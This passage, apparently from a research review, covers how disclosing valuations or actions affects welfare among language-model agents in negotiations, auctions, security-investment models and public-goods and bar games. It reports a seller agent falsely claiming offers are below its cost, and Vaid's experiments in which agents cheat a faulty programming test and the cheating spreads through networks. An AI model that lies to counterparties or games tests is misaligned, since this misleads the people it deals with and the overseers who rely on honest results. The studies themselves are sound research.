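With ten goods instead of two, the agents have far more trades to choose from, and swapping whatever each has more of achieves only 43% to 72% of the maximum. All ten models proposed better trades when given exact values than when given rankings. Nine also achieved higher gains, with GPT-5.1's rising from 63.8% to 80.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. The larger markets also changed how much the agents could exploit each other, so the harder search may not be the only reason exact values helped.

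A further test gave the search for a trade to a mediator with no reason to exploit anyone. In 30 markets with two goods, a third copy of the model was told to maximise the owners' total gains. It proposed a single trade, which happened if both owners accepted it. Mediators given exact values came close to the maximum for all four models tested, but those given only rankings did worse than direct negotiation because they could not ask questions or revise their proposals. When the same models negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values. For a platform, this suggests giving exact valuations to a mediator and keeping them from the negotiators.

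Conversation can partly replace disclosure. Raising the message limit from two to twelve increased GPT-5.1 agents' gains by 30.6 percentage points when they knew only their own values, but by only 2.8 points when they were told each other's exact values. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, although the test used only six markets.

### More agreements, less equal ones

In the bargaining setting, every sale of a given item creates the same total gain, whatever the price. Erdogan and colleagues therefore scored how evenly the agents divided it. If the seller gets a share s of the gain, the score is

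```
4 · s · (1 − s)
```

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side gets everything. A failed negotiation also scores 0. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. A price of 60 scores 1, and a price of 78, which gives the seller 95% of the gain, scores 0.19.

For two of the models, exact valuations led to more sales at less equal prices. The partial information in this table is that a mutually profitable price exists:

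| Model and message limit | Information | Negotiations that ended in a sale | Average score of the sales | Average score with failures counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Partial | 70% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| | Exact | 93% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Partial | 80% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| | Exact | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Whether disclosure helped the Grok 4.7 agents depends on how welfare is calculated. When they knew each other's exact valuations, they completed every sale, so their total gain in money was as high as possible, but their equality score fell by three quarters.

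Most of the gain went to whichever agent spoke first. With a limit of two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. The first agent can demand almost all of the surplus if it knows the other's valuation, but otherwise has to leave a margin for error. Exact valuations raised GPT-5.1 sellers' share from 69% to 97% when they spoke first and lowered it from 27% to 0.4% when they spoke second. Longer negotiations made the division more equal for several models. With exact valuations, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's sales rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. At six messages, exact valuations improved the overall score for seven of the ten models.

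Sharing exact valuations helped most when the possible gain was small. In one negotiation where agents knew only their own valuations, the item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent, offered 23.3, then 25 and then 26. Each offer would have given the seller a profit, but the seller, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent, said each was below its cost and asked for 45 and then 34. They made no deal. In its private notes on the offer of 25, the seller had calculated a profit of 2.6. If both valuations had been public, the buyer would have known the seller's claim about its cost was false, and both would have known the price had to be between 22.4 and 26.6.

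When the possible gain is large, many prices benefit both sides and agents can find one without help. From exact valuations, each agent then mainly learns how much it can demand. In tests that paired different models, all six pairs scored higher with exact valuations when the gain was at most 15. When the gain was above 35, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower with exact valuations on a scale of 100, while the other three scored 2 to 9 points higher.

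### An auction with three buyers and three sellers

In the double auction, each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when the next bid is below the next asking price. Each successful pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and asking price.

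Suppose the traders have the following values and costs. The prices are invented to show how exact information can change them:

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from trade | Bid and asking price, rankings only | Bid and asking price, exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 70 and 30 | 52 and 48 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 62 and 38 | 48 and 52 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 55 and 45 | 45 and 55 |

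With rankings only, all three pairs trade at 50 and the total gain is 180. With exact values, only the first pair trades, and the total falls to 80, or 44% of the maximum.

The third pair shows why each side asks for more. The buyer learns that the seller's cost is only 30, so a bid of 45 would still leave the seller a profit. The seller learns that the item is worth 70 to the buyer, so an asking price of 55 would still leave the buyer a gain. If the other pairs' prices stay as they were, the results for these two are:

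| | Seller asks 45 | Seller asks 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer bids 55 | Buyer gains 20, seller 20 | Buyer gains 15, seller 25 |
| Buyer bids 45 | Buyer gains 25, seller 15 | No trade |

Either trader gains 5 by demanding more if the other does not. If both demand more, the trade fails and each loses 20. Either one would have done better by giving way, so the failed trade is not an equilibrium. The jam that the language-model drivers created by avoiding an empty road was not an equilibrium either.

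The traders could avoid this failure even when they know each other's exact values. If all six named the same price between 30 and 70, every pair would trade and nobody could gain by naming a different price. But buyers prefer 30, sellers prefer 70, and the traders cannot talk to each other to agree on a price.

### Good pairs that failed to trade

Total gains fell with exact values for nine of the ten models. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash. The largest declines were more than 30 percentage points:

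| Model | Gains with rankings | Gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With either kind of information, the auction's pairings could have produced more than 99% of the maximum gains for every model. Since the pairing rule already matches the right partners, exact values do little to improve the matches but lead agents to bargain harder over price. For all ten models, sellers who knew the exact values asked for prices further above their costs, and for nine models, buyers bid further below their values.

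The damage from revealing exact values depended on the gain from the last worthwhile pair. When this gain was large, as in the example, revealing exact values reduced the number of trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. When the gain was between 2 and 8, revealing them increased the number of trades for several models. If the third buyer's value were 52 and the third seller's cost 47, the two could trade only at a price between 47 and 52, and exact values would let them identify this range. Missing that trade would also reduce the group's total gain by only 5 out of 145.

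In a test with four models and 15 markets, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only buyers were given exact values, and a larger share when only sellers were. The informed side can still end up with less money if the total gains shrink enough to outweigh its larger share.

### Markets with more than one model

A real market would probably include several models. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5). In auctions, telling agents each other's exact valuations lowered total gains for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Gains fell even in the three pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, although exact valuations had helped that model when it traded with copies of itself. An exchange operator could not have predicted this by testing each model separately.

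In the exchange of goods, results varied as much between pairings of different models as between single models. The pairing of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points when the agents were told each other's exact valuations. With the same information, the pairing of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points whenever one agent had more opportunity than the other to exploit its partner.

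### Larger and repeated auctions

A market with three buyers and three sellers gives each trader unusual power over the price. In the example, there is no fourth seller to undercut one who asks for 55. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies a similar market with m buyers and m sellers who know only their own valuations. The paper proves that in equilibrium, the gap between a trader's stated and true valuation shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency at least as fast as 1/m². With 30 traders on each side instead of three, the bound on the inefficiency would be a hundred times smaller. The theorem doesn't cover traders who know one another's valuations, and Erdogan and colleagues report no auctions with more than three traders on each side.

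Language-model agents may not follow this theory. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) placed 11 buyers and 11 sellers in an auction where they knew only their own valuations but could see and improve on one another's offers. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents achieved between 36% and 67% of the possible gains in each of five rounds. The agents typically improved their offers one cent at a time and refused to accept a price until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed. The round often ended before that happened. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, reaching 91% in the last round. Language-model agents can therefore lose trades by holding out for better prices even when nobody discloses valuations, though more time per round might have recovered some of these trades.

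Agents can reach agreement even when valuations are private. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) report that agents agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations, although only the buyer knew the demand for the product.

Experiments with people suggest that repetition may reduce the harm from disclosure. In a few early auctions run by the economist Vernon Smith, prices settled less reliably when everyone knew all values and costs. Smith attributed this to sellers holding out for higher prices when they could see the buyers' large gains. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (2018), Kimbrough and Smyth repeated the test with four buyers and four sellers, who called out offers and could revise them over five trading periods. Prices settled at the competitive level, and by the last period the traders completed 95% to 98% of the worthwhile trades. Prices failed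 to settle only when some traders could profit by holding back units, and this happened with private valuations too. Kimbrough and Smyth concluded that full information seemed only to change how traders divided the gains.

People in those auctions could respond to a refused offer by making a better one. The language-model agents in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions submitted only one price and had no chance to learn that it was too greedy. The two experiments differ in both the traders and the rules, so comparing them does not show which difference matters more. Running the language-model auction for several rounds would help separate the two effects.

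### Agents told to want only their own gain

The prompts also encouraged hard bargaining. In the exchange of goods, agents were told to pursue only their own utility, to consider the other agent's utility only to predict what it would accept, and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. In the bargaining task, they were told that there was no reward for agreement or fairness. Agents that expect to deal with the same partner again, or whose clients care about their reputation, might use the same information less aggressively. The mediator's results show how much a different objective can matter, though the mediator also worked under different rules.

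All models ran with low reasoning effort. The published confidence intervals account for variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market. A small change, such as Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 93.6% to 92.0% in auctions, could therefore be due to chance. The falls of more than 30 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are much harder to explain by chance.

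## Agents that observe each other's actions

The language-model traders in the previous section learned what goods were worth to one another. An operator can also control how much agents see of each other's actions. For example, an industry body could publish what each member spends on security, and a company that runs many AI agents could let them read one another's logs. Researchers have studied this choice with a mathematical model of firms that protect one another and with experiments on language-model agents.

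### Firms that protect one another

Many people use the same password on several websites, so each site is safer if the others guard their passwords well. This tempts a firm to leave the spending to others, which economists call free riding. In the model that Arefizadeh and colleagues use, the payoff of firm i is

```
S( x_i + Σ_j w_ij · x_j )  −  c_i · x_i
```

where x_i is the firm's own investment, w_ij is the share of firm j's investment that also protects firm i, and c_i is the cost of one unit. The benefit S rises with total protection, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A firm with no neighbours would invest until another unit was no longer worth its cost. Call that amount b_i. A firm with neighbours wants the same total protection, so it subtracts what it expects to get from them and buys the rest:

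```
next x_i  =  max( 0,  b_i − Σ_j w_ij · (latest estimate of x_j) )
```

The operator sorts the firms into fixed groups and truthfully announces only the average investment of each group. Firms use the average of firm j's group as their estimate of x_j. If every firm has a group to itself, disclosure is complete. The study, *Compartmental observability approach for the optimal transparency problem in multi-agent systems*, appeared in *Automatica* in 2022.

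### Three firms and five groupings

Suppose firms A, B and C would each invest 100 units if they were alone. Half of A's investment also protects B, and 80% of B's also protects C. Each firm's payoff is 20 times the square root of its protection, minus its investment.

If the operator groups A with C, B sees only their average. Starting from zero, B's investment in successive rounds is 100, 50, 70, 60, 64 and 62, and it settles at 62.5. It has to settle because no firm here gets more than 80% of another's investment as protection. If no firm's investment changes by more than 10 units in one round, no group average does either, so no firm changes its investment by more than 8 in the next. The changes keep shrinking, and by the same argument the investments can settle at only one set of values. Arefizadeh and colleagues prove this for any grouping, provided each firm's weights w_ij sum to less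 than 1.

Three firms can form five different groupings:

| Groups | A invests | B invests | C invests | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 100 | 50 | 60 | 390.0 |
| B with C | 100 | 50 | 57.1 | 390.0 |
| A with B | 100 | 60 | 36 | 397.1 |
| A with C | 100 | 62.5 | 50 | 399.6 |
| All together | 100 | 65.1 | 44.2 | 401.5 |

Complete disclosure is no better than any of the other disclosure policies. When B sees A's exact investment, it buys only 50 units, ignoring the protection that a larger purchase would give C. When B instead sees an average that includes a smaller investor, A's investment looks lower, so B buys more. This lowers B's payoff by less than one unit, because its investment is still close to its own best choice. C can then spend less, and its payoff rises by between 7 and 12 units.

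The benefit depends on firms taking the averages at face value. With A and C grouped, B aims for 100 units of protection and gets 112.5, which it might eventually notice. If B knew A's payoff, it could also work out that A always buys 100. Firms in the model also ignore what their own investment reveals about the rest of their group. Arefizadeh and colleagues justify this by assuming many firms, but this example has only three.

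### Searching through the groupings

Ten firms can form 115,975 groupings, which a computer can check one by one. Fifty firms can form about 10^47, so Arefizadeh and colleagues replace the search with an easier problem in three steps:

- They approximate where investments will settle by letting each firm respond once to what the others would buy if alone. This is accurate when firms protect one another only weakly.
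- They write a grouping as a table that gives the weight of every firm in the estimate of every other. In a real grouping, firms in a group of four each have a weight of one quarter, and firms outside it have zero. The relaxed problem also allows weights in between. It has no false peaks, so standard methods can solve it quickly.
- They treat the resulting weights as the strengths of ties in a network and use a program that finds clusters. The clusters become the groups.

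The operator can protect privacy by setting a minimum group size, which limits how large any weight can be.

One example grouped ten firms to minimise free riding, measured as the share of b_i that each firm does not buy, summed over all firms. The method chose the same four groups as a search of every possible grouping: firms 1, 5 and 8; firms 2 and 9; firms 3, 6, 7 and 10; and firm 4 alone. When each group had to have at least three firms, firm 4 joined firms 2 and 9, and the two searches again agreed. An example with 50 firms maximised total payoff instead, but nobody could check that result against every possible grouping.

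Arefizadeh and colleagues report the best groupings without saying how much they improve matters. For the ten firms, the published values and the best-response rule give these results:

| What the operator announces | Total free riding | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's investment | 3.96 | 30,170 |
| Averages of the best four groups | 3.04 | 30,120 |
| Averages of the best groups of three or more | 3.07 | 30,160 |
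| One average for all ten | 3.80 | 29,520 |

The best grouping cuts free riding by almost a quarter but does not raise the total payoff, because it can lead firms to overinvest. With full disclosure, firm 3 buys 7 units because firm 10 already protects it well. In the best grouping, firm 3 underestimates firm 10's investment and buys 98 units, many of which are worth less to it than they cost. The amount of free riding is therefore a poor measure of welfare. A single average for all the firms was best for A, B and C but is the worst of these four policies here.

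### Ten agents and up to ninety links

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many other agents each language-model agent could observe. Ten copies of a small version of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) played each of six games for 20 rounds. A one-way link let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The researchers added between 0 and all 90 possible links at random after the first round, and ran each setting 12 times. Including tests that varied who observed whom and when, they completed 1,080 runs.

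Even without links, agents saw their own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the number of people at the bar. The lowest setting therefore hid other agents' individual actions but not the overall result.

In three of the games, an agent that pursues its own interest broadly helps the group:

- Unknown option: an agent takes a sure 10 points or pays 8 to try an option that is worth 24 to everyone.
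- Guessing a sum: the agents' guesses should add up to a hidden number.
- Stag hunt: choosing "stag" pays 20 if all ten agents do it and nothing otherwise, while "hare" always pays 12.

In the other three, an agent can gain at the group's expense:

- Public goods: each agent has 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplies by five and divides equally.
- Threshold public goods: the pool pays nothing until contributions reach 800 tokens, and then pays 40 points to each agent in every remaining round.
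- Crowded bar: going out is worth more than staying at home unless too many others go.

The welfare score is the total payoff of all ten agents, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In the guessing game, each agent's payoff is the negative of the group's distance from the hidden number.

| Game | No links | 25 links | 70 links | 90 links | Rank correlation with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
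| Unknown option | 1,823 | 1,976 | 2,014 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Guessing a sum | −8,640 | −7,545 | −6,239 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 1,857 | 2,411 | 2,408 | +0.06* |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 8,735 | 6,204 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 3,482 | 3,572 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 196 | 154 | 125 | −0.54 |

\* Could be due to chance.

More observation raised welfare or left it about the same in the first three games and lowered it in the last three. The decline was not steady in the threshold game, where the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links and then recovered before its final drop. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spread free riding in this game but also helped agents reach the threshold together.

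### The crowded bar

The bar game comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who based it on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. People decide each week whether to go, knowing only how many went before. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes Arthur's version, in which each person has several rules for predicting attendance and uses whichever has recently worked best. Attendance keeps fluctuating around the bar's capacity. The variety of rules matters because if everyone made the same prediction, they would all go or all stay at home.

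In Ilami and Heydari's version, an agent that goes to the bar gains 10 points if at most six of the ten agents go and loses 2 points otherwise. An agent that stays home gains 1 point.

| Agents at the bar | Total payoff in the round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 7 | −11 |
| 10 | −20 |

The agents' scores correspond to about 15 points a round with no links and just under 10 with all 90 links. With full observation, they would have done slightly better if everyone had stayed at home every night. The group would have averaged about 40 if each agent had tossed a coin. The language-model drivers on two roads also did no better than coin tosses.

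Having six agents at the bar is the best result for the group and also an equilibrium. A seventh agent would lose 3 points by going instead of staying at home, and any of the six who left would lose 9. The harm therefore comes from agents failing to reach this equilibrium, whereas in the public-goods game the equilibrium itself is bad for the group.

### Giving less when others are visible

Each token an agent gives to the public-goods pool returns half a token to that agent and five to the group as a whole. A selfish agent therefore keeps all its tokens, although each of the ten agents would earn 100 points per round if they all gave everything and only 20 if they all gave nothing. Judging by their scores, the agents gave an average of about 13 tokens without links and about 6 with all 90. Of the transparency levels tested, the best was at or near zero.

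*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 studies of public-goods games with 5,565 participants. People gave about 6 percentage points more of their money when they could see each member's contribution, and about 12 points less when they could see each member's earnings. The two kinds of feedback contain much the same information, since anyone who knows the rules can calculate the earnings from the contributions. Fiala and Suetens suggest that people who see earnings may imitate the highest earner, who is also the person who gave the least.

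They also examined 18 studies in which participants played competing firms. Seeing each rival's profit made the firms collude less, which helps their customers. As in the earlier example of two firms, the effect on welfare depends on whether the measure of welfare includes the customers.

### Who should observe whom

Ilami and Heydari also fixed the number of links at 40 and changed their pattern. In the hub pattern, a few agents had many links. In the regular pattern, all agents had the same number. A well-mixed pattern avoided separate communities, and the last pattern had two tight groups with a single bridge between them. The pattern made little or no difference in the three games where individual and group interests agree. In the others, the scores were:

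| Game | Hub | Regular | Well mixed | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| Crowded bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

The two-group pattern had the lowest score in all three games, 13% to 33% below the best. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad habits take hold inside each group because agents see too little of what happens outside it. But every agent in both groups also received the overall result of each round. The two-group pattern was also clearly worse than all the others only in the public-goods game. In the other two games, its score was within the margin of error of the regular pattern's, even though, by their own measure, behaviour should spread fastest in the regular pattern.

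The structure of the network has mattered less in experiments with people. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) put groups of 24 people in five kinds of network, from separate cliques to random links, and found no significant difference in contributions between them. The network also determined who shared in whose contributions, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of observation.

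The timing of observation had no reliable effect. Ilami and Heydari compared constant disclosure with greater disclosure in early or late rounds, and treat the differences they found as preliminary.

### Does observation spread whatever is common?

Ilami and Heydari attribute their results to copying. Agents shift their actions towards those they observe, which spreads the behaviour that already prevails. Whether this helps or hurts the group depends on whether that behaviour is good for it. In their equation, an agent's next action is a weighted average of its own last action, the average action of the agents it observes, and a target that depends on the game.

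A test for copying compared each agent's change of action with what the agents it observed had done a round earlier, and with what the other agents had done. In five games, agents moved towards those they observed. In the public-goods game, for instance, an agent gave about 0.4 tokens more for each extra token that the observed agents had given on average. In the bar game, where everyone wants to avoid a crowd, agents moved away from what they had observed, so the explanation there has to be that they avoid the crowd together rather than copy one another.

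Copying alone does not explain the fall in contributions either. Suppose one agent gives 12 tokens and another gives 6, and each moves halfway towards the other. Both then give 9, and the total is still 18. The equation also predicts the same total when everyone observes everyone as when there are no links. For contributions to fall from 13 tokens to 6, something else must happen, such as agents following low contributors more readily than high ones. The published test does not measure this difference. Suri and Watts tested for it in people by planting players who always gave everything or nothing. The other players were as likely to give less because of a low contributor as to give more because of a high one.

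An experiment on cheating shows that observation can also spread behaviour that is rare at first. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate among the others reached 30% within a few rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

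The cheat may have spread because it was the only code that passed the test, so agents who saw it also learned how to pass. Cheating reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, so more information could also help. Vaid measured rule-breaking rather than welfare, so the experiment supports the claim that observed behaviour spreads but does not show how many links are best.

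### When do individual and group interests agree?

Economic theory supports a version of the claim that the effect of information depends on this agreement. *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan) studies a broad class of economies in which people's choices affect one another. More accurate information always raises welfare if the equilibrium already makes the best possible use of the available information. Otherwise, information can also widen or narrow the gap between the equilibrium and the best outcome. *Social Value of Public Information*, described earlier, gives a well-known case in which information is harmful.

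This theory assumes that agents reach an equilibrium. The bar game has an equilibrium that is best for the group, but observation still did harm because the agents did not reach it. An operator therefore cannot reliably predict the effect of disclosure from the rules of a game. Ilami and Heydari similarly say that the direction of the effect depends on how the agents actually behave. They advise asking which behaviour greater visibility would amplify, and an operator may have to run a trial to find out.

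Six games are also a small sample for a general rule. Even if the direction of the effect were unrelated to whether interests agree, the three games with agreement would have the three highest correlations by chance one time in 20. The threshold game could arguably belong to either class, since it rewards both free riding and coordination. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in short trial runs until information could change the results, so the size of the effects may not be typical.

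### One small model and one bar

All ten agents ran on the same model, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026. With 90 links, each prompt also listed the actions of nine other agents, and a small model may handle longer prompts less well. Runs with equally long lists of irrelevant content would help separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of observation.

Other models may respond to the same observations in the opposite way. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that some language models became more cooperative over repeated public-goods games, while others kept more of their money. If observation spreads whatever agents already do, it could raise contributions in a group that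 starts out generous. In *Integrated Design and Governance of Agentic AI Systems through Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024), agents cooperated more when they learned that cooperation was common in their network and less when they learned it was rare, which fits this idea.

The bar was the only congestion game, so the congestion result rests on one set of payoffs and one prompt, which told agents that going out was usually the better choice. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with three or four agents and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, whereas agents attending at random, with a probability set to match the capacity, would have exceeded it in 26% to 31%. The comparison of model sizes did not hold every other setting constant. The results suggest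 that poor coordination in such games is not limited to one small model. However, all the agents could see past attendance, so the results do not show whether hiding it would have helped.
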